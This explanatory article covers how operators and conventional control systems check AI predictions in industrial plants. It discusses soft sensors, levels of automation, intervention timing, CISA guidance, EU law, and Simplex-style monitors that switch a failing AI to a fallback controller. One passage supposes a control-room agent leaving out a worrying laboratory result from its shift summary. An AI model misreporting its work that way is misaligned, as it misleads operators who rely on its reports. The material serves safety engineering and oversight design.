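# Human and supervisory control of AI predictions in industrial systems

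## How industrial plants are controlled and where AI predictions enter

Human and supervisory control of AI predictions is how people and conventional control systems check, limit and correct the output of AI models in industrial plants. Factories, refineries, power stations and cooling plants use these models to estimate quantities that instruments cannot measure quickly, warn of equipment faults and choose operating targets. The models are sometimes wrong, and a wrong prediction can have physical effects, such as causing a valve to open. Most of the safeguards against such errors predate the AI models. They include automatic controllers, control-room operators, alarms and separate shutdown systems. The alternative is a fully automated loop, in which the AI's outputs act on the process and nobody is assigned to monitor it.

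### The control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a controller measures a process, compares the reading with a target (the setpoint) and adjusts equipment to bring the two together. The trade magazine Control Global (2018) gives the example of a tank of liquid in which a lever connects a float on the surface to a valve on the outflow pipe. When more liquid flows in, the rising level lifts the float, which opens the valve wider and lets the extra liquid drain. Every larger loop has the same parts: a sensor (here, the float), a controller (the lever) and an actuator (the valve).

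The lever performs proportional control, moving the valve in proportion to the error. *Feedback Controllers*, a set of UCSB course slides, defines that error as the setpoint minus the measured value. The weakness of proportional control is that a permanent rise in inflow makes the level settle above the setpoint, because the valve has to stay wider open and the float can hold it there only by riding higher.

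A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds two terms to deal with this and with sudden changes. The integral term adds up past error and keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so the valve starts to move early in a fast rise. *PID Controller*, documentation from the chip maker Microchip, describes the three terms as handling the present, the past and the future. Monsen (2023), writing for the International Society of Automation, calls PID the most common industrial technology for closed-loop control.

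A PID controller cannot check whether its sensor reading is correct. If a level float takes on water and sits 10 centimetres too low (an invented figure), an electronic PID loop that uses it will hold the level 10 centimetres too high while the display shows zero error. A loop that uses an AI estimate instead of the float has the same weakness.

### From one valve to a whole plant

A plant has many such loops, in layers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes them in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (the computers and devices that act on physical equipment). The bottom layer is the field instruments, which are sensors, valves, motors and switches. Local controllers, often programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers), run the individual loops. The operators' control system is the layer above. On a single site such as a refinery, this is usually a distributed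 control system (DCS). For pipelines, power grids and other scattered equipment, it is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Both collect readings, display them, raise alarms and let operators change setpoints.

In supervisory control, a person or program works one level above the individual loops, monitoring them and changing their setpoints or modes. One loop can also supervise another. For example, the output of a temperature loop can be the setpoint of a steam flow loop. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, so a person cannot take over from the fastest loops, though a person can still choose their setpoints.

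Model predictive control (MPC), which many large plants add above their PID loops, brought prediction into plant control long before the current generation of AI. A PID loop usually handles one measurement and one valve, while an MPC program handles several of each together. The program uses a model of the process to forecast how temperatures, flows and product quality would respond to possible moves over the coming minutes or hours. It picks the sequence of moves that best meets the targets without crossing any limit, sends only the first move to the PID loops, then recalculates with new measurements.

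The safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. NIST notes that it is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a control system failure does not disable it, though some modern designs let the two communicate. Where the two are separate, a wrong AI prediction can ruin a batch without disabling the emergency shutdown.

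### What AI models supply

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, sorts AI uses by plant layer. It places predictive machine learning models in the operating layers and large language models mostly in the business networks above them. The table follows that order and adds soft sensors, model predictive control (MPC) and the safety system.

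| Layer | Conventional job | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Field instruments | Measure the process and move valves and motors | No predictions; this layer produces the data that models learn from |
| Local controllers | Hold each reading at its setpoint | Detection of local anomalies by small pre-trained models |
| Operators' control system | Displays, alarms, setpoint changes | Soft sensor estimates, early fault warnings, visual inspection results |
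| Site-wide supervision and MPC | Coordinate loops, store plant history | Maintenance predictions, recommended setpoints |
| Safety instrumented system | Bring the plant to a safe state | Nothing; it acts on fixed limits |

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from readings that are easy to obtain. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) explain that plants need soft sensors because measuring product quality often requires a laboratory sample, which plants take once per eight-hour shift or once a day, while temperature and flow readings arrive continuously. They judge soft sensing to be the most widespread machine learning application in the process industries, but of the 534 publications in their breakdown by method, only 13 reported use in a working plant; 414 tested models on industrial data and 107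 on simulations. Companies do not publish everything they install, so the true share in use is probably higher.

The other outputs differ from soft sensor estimates in how soon people learn that they were wrong. If a camera model wrongly labels a part defective, an inspector can pick up the part and correct the error within a minute. A maintenance prediction may take weeks to test. CISA describes a fictional model meant to warn of generator failure 30 days ahead, with premature replacement as the risk. If technicians replace a part because of the prediction, they may never learn whether it would have failed. Recommended setpoints are the hardest to judge because the plant runs at one setting at a time and no instrument records what another setting would have produced.

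### An example: the distillation column

The following example uses an invented column and invented numbers. The column separates two liquids by boiling them. Vapour rich in the lighter liquid rises to the top, where a condenser turns it back into liquid. Part of this liquid leaves as product. The rest, called the reflux, flows back down the column and washes heavier material out of the rising vapour. More reflux gives a purer product but takes more steam, because the column has to boil that liquid again.

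The impurity is the heavier liquid that still reaches the top. The customer's limit is 1.0%. No instrument on the column measures the impurity, so a soft sensor estimates it every minute from temperatures, pressures and flows. The standard deviation of its error is 0.05 percentage points. The laboratory measures the impurity every eight hours, so there are 480 estimates for each laboratory result. The residual is the laboratory's value minus the estimate for the same moment. If the laboratory finds 0.98% in a sample taken when the soft sensor estimated 0.90%, the residual is +0.08 percentage points.

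The AI system also recommends a setpoint for the reflux flow, which the operator can accept or replace. The operator can also change the steam setpoint, divert the product to a rework tank or ask the laboratory for an extra sample. If the operator switches the AI off, a fallback controller sets the reflux, using a conventional loop that holds a temperature near the top of the column. If the pressure climbs too high, the safety instrumented system cuts the steam, whatever the AI or the operator has chosen.

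Real columns resemble this one in most respects. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) tests soft sensors on data from a refinery's debutanizer, a column that removes butane. The sensors estimate in real time how much butane is left in the bottom product. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports on an experimental plant where researchers drew samples with a syringe for laboratory analysis about every 20 minutes, roughly 24 times as often as a plant that samples once a shift.

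### A wrong prediction and a wrong action

The size of a prediction error does not determine whether the action that follows is wrong. Suppose the column's true impurity is 0.70% and the soft sensor estimates 0.78%. The error is larger than usual, but the product still correctly goes to the sales tank. If the true impurity is 1.03% and the estimate is 0.97%, the error is smaller, but the operator has no reason to divert the product, and off-specification material flows into the sales tank.

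In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) measured how much the two kinds of error can differ. The simulation covered 20 building zones for 30 days. A controller boosted the ventilation whenever a zone's carbon dioxide reading reached 1,000 parts per million, and a reference controller applied the same rule to the true concentration. The two disagreed on 2.59% of decisions with ordinary sensor drift. Eight times that drift raised the disagreement to 7.00%, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely differed.

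I would not carry that result over to a chemical plant.

The ventilation boost had little effect on carbon dioxide in the simulated building. Levels exceeded the threshold 48.2% of the time with no boost and 41.3% of the time under the reference controller. Because the difference was only about seven percentage points, mistakes in using the boost could not do much harm. Saad Saoud also points out that the building is synthetic, and that a small error near a threshold can change an action with disproportionate consequences, as in the column at 1.03%.

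A prediction can also be correct while the recommended action is harmful. For example, the soft sensor may correctly estimate the impurity at 1.05% while the AI recommends a reflux change that raises it.

### Why predictions go wrong

Faulty sensors are the most obvious cause of wrong estimates. A soft sensor calculates its estimate from other measurements, so a thermometer that reads low shifts the result. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) distinguish a fixed offset, such as a shifted zero point, from a proportional distortion that grows with the reading. Working instruments also vary widely in accuracy. In the batch distillation plant, the best flow meters are accurate to within 0.06%, but a paddlewheel meter is accurate only to within 15%. A control loop can also hide a fault. If the thermometer that reads low is part of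 a temperature loop, the controller adds heat until the reading looks normal, and the fault shows up only in other measurements.

Drift is a gradual change in the process, the sensors or the inputs that makes a model less accurate. It can happen because equipment ages or the feed composition shifts. Zong and colleagues also include changes that no single sensor reveals, such as a process that responds more slowly after maintenance. According to Lawrence and colleagues, fewer than a third of soft sensors update their parameters as new samples arrive, so most depend on someone to notice the decline in accuracy.

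When the estimate is close to a limit, even a small drift in the soft sensor can make it much more likely that the true value is over the limit. An estimate of 0.90% for the column is two standard deviations below the 1.0% limit. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the true impurity exceeds the limit about 2.3% of the time. If the soft sensor drifts until it reads 0.05 points too low on average, that chance rises to about 16%. The next laboratory result would probably show a residual near +0.05, which is no larger than the usual error, so one sample is not enough to detect the drift.

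Conditions absent from the training data can immediately cause larger errors. Lawrence and colleagues note that plants change their operating conditions with product demand and raw material prices, and that a soft sensor built on data from one condition may perform poorly in another. If the column's training data covered only one supplier's feed, the first delivery from a new supplier falls outside that data. Zong and colleagues write that collecting new samples, analyzing them and retraining the model can take hours or days, during which the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production scheduling.

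A model can also predict well and still recommend the wrong action, because it does not capture the effects of actions. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) describes a distillation case that MacGregor and colleagues published in 1991. More reflux raises purity, but the plant's records showed high reflux alongside low purity because the operators and the controller raised the reflux whenever purity fell. A model fitted to those records can predict purity accurately as long as the operators and the controller keep responding in the same way. If the plant uses the model to choose the reflux, it will recommend reducing reflux when purity is too low.

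Cleaning the data may not fix this. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025), drawing on work at a sugar mill, reports that the controller running during data collection affects the data, and that filtering could not remove this effect at the mill. Engineers get better evidence from a step test, in which they deliberately change a setpoint and record what follows. Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem because they compare predictions with what happened and don't test other actions.

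### Three modes of operation

How far any of these errors spreads depends on who or what acts on the AI's output. In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and an operator decides whether to enter it. In supervised automatic mode, the control system carries out the AI's actions without approval while an operator watches and can take over. In fully automated mode, the control system carries them out and nobody is assigned to watch in real time.

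In advisory mode, a bad reflux recommendation does not affect the column unless the operator enters it. In supervised automatic mode, the reflux changes within a minute, and the operator has to notice the change and reverse it. In fully automated mode, the error continues until an automatic check, an alarm or the next laboratory result exposes it. The PID loops and the safety instrumented system can run in all three modes, so a fair comparison of AI with and without an operator watching should include these protections in both cases.

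Many authors speak instead of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they disagree about what the phrases mean. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction by Baum and Laux. A person is in the loop if the process produces no output without them, and on the loop if they stand outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override its result. By that definition, the operator is in the loop in advisory mode and on the loop in supervised automatic mode. Baum and Laux count only being on the loop as oversight proper. An operator who approves every recommendation out of habit is still in the loop but does not stop any bad recommendations.

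*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines the terms differently, using "in the loop" when a person gives active feedback and "on the loop" when a person supervises a low-risk system, so the definition depends partly on the level of risk. Industrial usage also varies. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the system recommends and the operator keeps the final authority. NIST applies "human in the loop" to a monitoring system without AI, where a person reads a sensor value and acts on it. CISA uses the phrase both for recommendations that engineers review and for points at which people can intervene in an AI that acts directly on the process.

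*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the confusion over "human in the loop" to separate histories. In aviation the person in the loop prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises an action, and in machine learning the person's feedback trains the model. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the use of the phrase to reassure people without stating the person's role. It also criticises the confusion of a feedback loop with a decision process, which matters in practice in a plant because the loops are real equipment. The column's operator may approve every reflux setpoint and still have no part in the PID loop that moves the reflux valve.

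## Deciding how much authority to give the AI

The three modes condense a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sound signals travel slowly through water, so an operator on a ship could not steer every movement of a vehicle on the seabed, and its designers had to decide which choices to leave to the computer. The table paraphrases the ten levels as Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and matches each level to the closest of the three modes.

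| Level | What the computer does | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No AI |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Advisory |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Supervised automatic |
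| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervised automatic or fully automated |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Supervised automatic or fully automated |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | Supervised automatic or fully automated |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Fully automated |

Levels 7 to 9 each fit two modes because the scale describes only the computer's behaviour, not the operator's. For example, an AI at level 7 reports every reflux change it makes. With the same software and settings, the column is in supervised automatic mode if an operator reads the reports and can take over, but fully automated if nobody is there to read them.

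### Separate levels for separate functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mostly describe decisions, while automation also gathers and interprets information. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, so one system can have a high level for analysis and a low level for action.

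| Function | Column in advisory mode | Column in supervised automatic mode | Maintenance prediction | Safety instrumented system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: instruments report continuously | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | High: the soft sensor estimates impurity | High | High: a model forecasts a failure | High: logic compares pressure with a fixed limit |
| Deciding | Medium: the AI recommends one setpoint | High: the AI chooses the setpoint | Medium: the AI recommends a repair date | High |
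| Acting | Low: the operator enters the setpoint | High: the control system enters it | Low: a technician replaces the part | High: the system cuts the steam |

Moving the column from advisory to supervised automatic mode changes only the last two rows. In both modes, the decision relies on an unchecked estimate from the soft sensor. Suppose the estimate is 0.97% and the true impurity is 1.03%. The AI recommends no change, and the operator who reviews that recommendation sees the same 0.97%. Requiring approval therefore protects the column much less against bad information than against a bad decision made on good information, such as a reflux cut while purity is visibly falling.

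To choose the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues look first at the effects on the operator: workload, awareness of what the process is doing, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong outcome would be. For air traffic control, they accept high automation of the two information functions if it is reliable. For risky decisions, they want the computer to suggest an action and leave the controller to carry it out. They make an exception where people have no time to respond. For example, a nuclear reactor drops its control rods automatically because an operator cannot reliably act soon enough to prevent an accident.

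### Four questions for choosing a mode

The choice of mode depends on how fast an error does harm, whether anyone can undo the harm, whether anyone could notice the error, and the consequences of waiting for a person. Engineers need to answer these questions separately for each kind of action, since one AI system may take several. The column's AI might adjust the reflux by 1% on its own but need approval for a 10% change (invented figures).

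It makes sense to settle first whether operators could notice the AI's errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. If no reading on the column would look wrong until the product had reached the customer, an operator would approve a bad setpoint in advisory mode and let it take effect in supervised automatic mode. In that case, the plant needs another measurement, a tighter limit on the AI's moves, or a conventional controller in the AI's place.

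If the operator could notice the error, the next question is whether they could intervene before it does harm. If they could not, the action is unsuitable for supervised automatic mode unless an automatic protection prevents harm until they can.

A plant can accept more risk of a late intervention when the harm is reversible. Off-specification product in a sales tank is expensive, but the plant can usually distil it again. An action that could burst a vessel needs independent protection in every mode, however alert the operator is, because the damage can't be undone.

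When advisory and automatic modes are both safe enough, the choice between them depends on how much a delay matters. If a model predicts a generator failure 30 days ahead, an engineer can take a day to review the prediction with almost no loss. A needless replacement costs money, so advisory mode suits this case. But if each small reflux adjustment waits 20 minutes for an operator, the column uses extra steam. Some plants have therefore moved such adjustments from advice to automatic control, as Google did with its data-centre cooling in 2018. Measuring performance in both modes can show whether the saving outweighs the extra errors.

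Some actions need no human supervision. In Saad Saoud's simulated building, wrong ventilation decisions did hardly any harm, so paying someone to supervise them would have brought almost no benefit.

### The timing test

An operator can prevent an AI error from causing harm only if they can notice it, diagnose it and act early enough for the plant to respond before the harm occurs.

Suppose that in supervised automatic mode the AI cuts the column's reflux too far, and off-specification product reaches the sales tank 12 minutes later. The operator takes 3 minutes to notice a problem, 5 to trace it to the AI's setpoint and 2 to enter a better one, and the column takes another 4 to respond. With these invented numbers, the correction takes 14 minutes, so human intervention alone is 2 minutes too slow. To prevent this, the operator would have to enter the new setpoint within 8 minutes instead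 of 10.

The next table compares some ways to gain time, again with invented numbers. The last column assumes that the total is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes when a person is involved and less when the response is automatic.

| Arrangement | Notice | Diagnose | Act | Plant response | Total (minutes) | Interventions that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the displays | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 75% |
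| An alarm announces the fault | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 50% |
| Operator diverts the product instead of correcting the reflux | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 37% |
| An alarm, with orders to switch the AI off at once and diagnose later | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5% |
| Automatic switch to the fallback controller | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Under 1% |

The average time to divert the product is within the 12-minute limit, but more than a third of responses still take too long. The average therefore has to be well below the limit. Long delays are probably more common than a normal distribution would give, because an operator who is on the phone or dealing with another alarm can take far longer than usual. Operators can save the most time by switching off the AI before diagnosing the problem, but this works only if switching it off is safe whatever the cause.

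The 3 minutes allowed for noticing the error also depend on the error showing on the displays. When the soft sensor drifts, every display looks normal and the next laboratory result is four hours away on average. Operator training cannot close the gap between that wait and the 12-minute limit.

At level 6 of the scale, the veto period, the control system delays the AI's move, and the 12 minutes start only when the move goes ahead. On the column, the veto period would have to last at least 8 minutes to give the operator time to notice and diagnose a bad setpoint. If the AI proposed a new setpoint every 5 minutes, the operator would often have two proposals pending at once. Moves also go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, so an operator who is busy elsewhere lets every move through. Advisory mode requires the operator's approval for each move, which is safer for the column when the operator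 is busy, unless the move is urgent. If the operator approves a bad setpoint, correcting it takes the same 14 minutes.

### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies advised owners of critical infrastructure to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They cited safety and latency, the risk that the AI responds too slowly for the equipment it controls. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest passing its output through the plant's existing change management process, in which engineers review and authorise modifications.

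The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Such a case fails the first step of the timing test, and assigning another person to watch would not necessarily fix it. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies rely partly on the control system to detect problems, using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes of state to create points where a person can decide whether to intervene. The guidance also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that trigger the return when the AI's performance drops.

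The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information.

Beyond that, the guidance is voluntary and leaves much to the plant. "Limit" is weaker than "forbid", and the agencies set no response times and list no permitted actions. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine agencies, asks in its summary for a human in the loop only in critical decisions (NSA, 2025). A refinery that automated small reflux changes and required human approval for large ones could reasonably claim to follow either wording.

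### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the EU's AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires that AI systems the Act classes as high-risk be designed so that people can oversee them during use. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system in a safe state. If the column's AI counted as high-risk, its stop button would have to hand the reflux to the fallback controller rather than freeze the AI's last reflux setpoint, because that setpoint might be the problem.

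Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not prescribe a mode or require a person to approve each industrial action. Supervised automatic mode can therefore comply, although oversight would be hard to call effective if correcting an error took 14 minutes and the error did harm in 12. Fully automated mode is harder to defend because the oversight has to work while the system is in use.

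Article 26 also requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the design and context of the work. The paper also finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce.

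Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI that count as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which can cover AI in a power station. Chemical plants and ordinary factories are not on the list, so their AI becomes high-risk mainly through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. Annex I covers AI that is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, if the product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

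Both annexes depend on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to protect people's health and safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's preamble, AI meant solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. The invented column's AI fits that description because it estimates product quality and saves steam, while a separate system guards against high pressure.

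The column's owner could not rely on the AI's purpose alone, though. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the failure test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. If a wrong reflux setpoint could overpressurise the column and nothing else would prevent it, the AI might well count as high-risk. Switching to advisory mode would not avoid the classification either. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports the European Commission's view that human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk. These readings rest on the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

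As of December 2026, Article 14 does not apply to any industrial system. The July amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union cited late technical standards as one reason. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reported in December 2025 that the European standard on human oversight was still being developed.

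Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. The preamble does not discuss retraining, which leaves unclear whether monthly updates to a plant's soft sensor would eventually end the exemption.

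### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The July amendment moved machinery, such as presses, packaging lines and robots, to the part of Annex I where the AI Act's oversight requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

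The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and contains rules on "self-evolving behaviour". An outside body must assess safety components that have such behaviour, use machine learning and perform safety functions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover any hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

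The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A vision system that keeps learning on the production line clearly shows it, but it is less clear whether the term covers a model that engineers train once, freeze and replace a year later.

The ergonomic rules also affect the choice of mode. A machine of this kind must, where relevant, communicate what it is going to do and why in a way operators can understand. Designers must also take account of the principle of avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Supervised automatic mode can easily require such monitoring if the operator's only job is to watch for a rare mistake. A manufacturer would do better to give the operator alarms and specific decisions than a screen to watch for eight hours.

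A distillation column is not obviously machinery, which the regulation defines largely by linked moving parts and a drive system. Its pumps are.

### What control-room agents may do without approval

Companies began selling AI agents for control rooms before any of these oversight duties took effect. Agents are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal, and some can operate other software. The makers' announcements from 2026 describe agents that inform operators, but contain little about permission to act.

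Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes four agents. One flags anomalies before conventional alarms go off, and one proposes solutions. The other two record operators' spoken or written observations and draft summaries for the next shift. ControlRooms says its system is live at more than 30 plants. The company does not describe any agent changing a setpoint or moving a valve, and it does not mention an approval step. As described, the agents provide information and advice but leave the action to people.

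Even a shift summary can do harm. If the agent leaves out that the laboratory found a residual of +0.15 percentage points at noon, three times the soft sensor's usual error, the next operator may trust an estimate that the previous operator had stopped trusting. ControlRooms also says that every alert, operator interaction and resolution makes its agents "smarter". If so, the agents' advice changes as the plant uses them, and a buyer would want to know who checks those changes.

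Emerson, which makes the Ovation control system for power and water plants, announced its own agents in July. The company claims they let operators resolve issues faster (*Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, Automation World, 2026). That implies a person still resolves the issue, but leaves unclear whether an agent may change a setpoint along the way.

A plant can set the AI's authority through the access it grants. CISA and its partners advise buyers to have the contract explicitly detail the AI features and the conditions under which the operator can disable them. In their example of a maintenance system, the AI has read-only access to the plant's data, so it can still give bad advice but cannot send a setpoint to the control system.

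## Limiting AI actions with conventional control systems

Read-only access keeps an AI from sending a bad setpoint, but it also rules out automatic control. A plant that lets its AI change setpoints can put a conventional program between the AI and the PID loops to check every request. The program works the same way in all three operating modes, but it matters most in fully automated mode, where nobody is watching.

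### One setpoint through the checks

Suppose the column's AI also controls the steam and can request a new flow every five minutes. The steam flow is 10.0 tonnes per hour (t/h), and the AI requests 9.0 t/h to save energy. If the product flow stays the same, less steam leaves less vapour to turn into reflux, so the impurity rises. This table shows the checks on the request in order, using invented numbers.

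| Check | Rule | Result for the request of 9.0 t/h |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and recent data | Every input is within its instrument's range, less than two minutes old and not frozen | Passes |
| Absolute limits | Steam stays between 9.4 and 11.5 t/h | Raised to 9.4 |
| Rate of change | The largest step is 0.2 t/h | Raised to 9.8 |
| Predicted effect | Predicted impurity plus twice its uncertainty is at most 1.0% | 0.88 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.98, passes |
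| Execution | The steam loop receives the checked setpoint | 9.8 sent |

The data check comes first because the later checks use the same data. The check of the predicted effect comes after the two limits because the program has to test 9.8, the setpoint the steam loop would receive, not the original 9.0.

A rate limit only delays a bad output that the AI keeps repeating. If the AI outputs 9.0 every time, the two limits allow 9.8 now, 9.6 in five minutes and 9.4 in ten. An operator or another check can intervene during those ten minutes.

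Five minutes later, the AI requests 9.6 t/h. This is within both limits, but the process model predicts an impurity of 0.92%. The program rejects the request because 0.92 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.02, which is above the customer's limit of 1.0%. If the errors are normally distributed, the true impurity would exceed that limit about 5.5% of the time. The rule allows at most about 2.3%, which corresponds to a predicted impurity of 0.90%. This example includes only the soft sensor's usual error, and a real forecast would also include the process model's error.

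Engineers have to decide when the program should correct a request and when it should reject it. Correcting 9.0 t/h to 9.8 t/h is reasonable if the AI is only changing the setpoint too fast. A request for 2.0 t/h suggests a fault in the AI or its inputs, and the same correction to 9.8 t/h would hide the fault. The program can record every correction and switch steam control to a fallback controller after several large ones in a row. It also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. Holding the last setpoint is safe only while the process is steady, and in fully automated mode no operator is there to choose a better one.

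The absolute and rate limits don't need a model of the process, so a drifting soft sensor cannot weaken them. It can weaken the predicted-effect check, however. If the soft sensor reads 0.05 percentage points low, a request that should produce a prediction of 0.95% produces one of 0.90% and passes. Google also placed constraint checks between its AI and its data-centre cooling equipment.

### Switching to a trusted controller in time

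The checks so far apply to one request at a time, but the Simplex architecture can take control away from the AI entirely. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a 20-year-old software architecture for process control. Simplex has three parts: an advanced controller whose safety is unproven, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. On the column, the AI would be the advanced controller and the conventional temperature loop would be the fallback.

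A second copy of the AI would be a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated systems remain vulnerable to design faults shared by every copy, and such faults are common in systems that learn.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses "run time assurance" for the wider family of methods that monitor an unverified controller and change its unsafe commands. Engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor again, which suits an AI that they retrain often. The controller can also be a person, such as the student pilot of an F-16 who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover, but could do nothing more. During the third call, an automatic system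 levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition using two sets of states. Admissible states violate no safety constraint or operating limit. Recoverable states are a subset of the admissible states, and a system that starts in this subset stays in it under the fallback controller. Some admissible states are not recoverable because physical systems have inertia.

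Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between admissible and recoverable states with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no brakes can stop the car in time. If the car's maximum deceleration is *a*, its distance to the wall is *d* and its speed is *v*, its state is recoverable only when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. At the wall, *d* is zero, so the only recoverable speed is zero. A monitor that intervenes only at the hazard limit therefore works only if the system has already stopped moving towards it.

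Suppose the column's impurity can rise by at most 0.02 percentage points per minute, and the fallback controller needs four minutes to stop the rise (invented figures). If the monitor switches to the fallback at the 1.0% limit, the impurity can reach 1.08%, so the monitor has to switch by 0.92% to keep the impurity within the limit. The monitor checks once a minute, and the impurity can rise another 0.02 points between checks, which lowers the switching point to 0.90%. Allowing for twice the soft sensor's usual error lowers it to 0.80%.

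A switching point of 0.80% would be expensive, because the plant would use extra steam to make the product purer than the customer requires. The monitor can save some of that steam by considering the rate of change as well as the level. An impurity of 0.95% that is holding steady is recoverable, while the same 0.95% climbing at 0.02 points per minute will reach 1.03%. (Both figures are true values; the allowance for sensor error comes on top.)

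In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) describe earlier systems that handed control to the safe controller only after the process had entered the unsafe region, so every handover followed at least one violation.

Engineers must also decide when the AI gets control back. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, the AI regains control as soon as the process is safe again. If the original fault is still there, control can switch between the AI and the fallback indefinitely. A latched design keeps the fallback active until a release condition is met, such as an engineer confirming that the soft sensor agrees with laboratory measurements.

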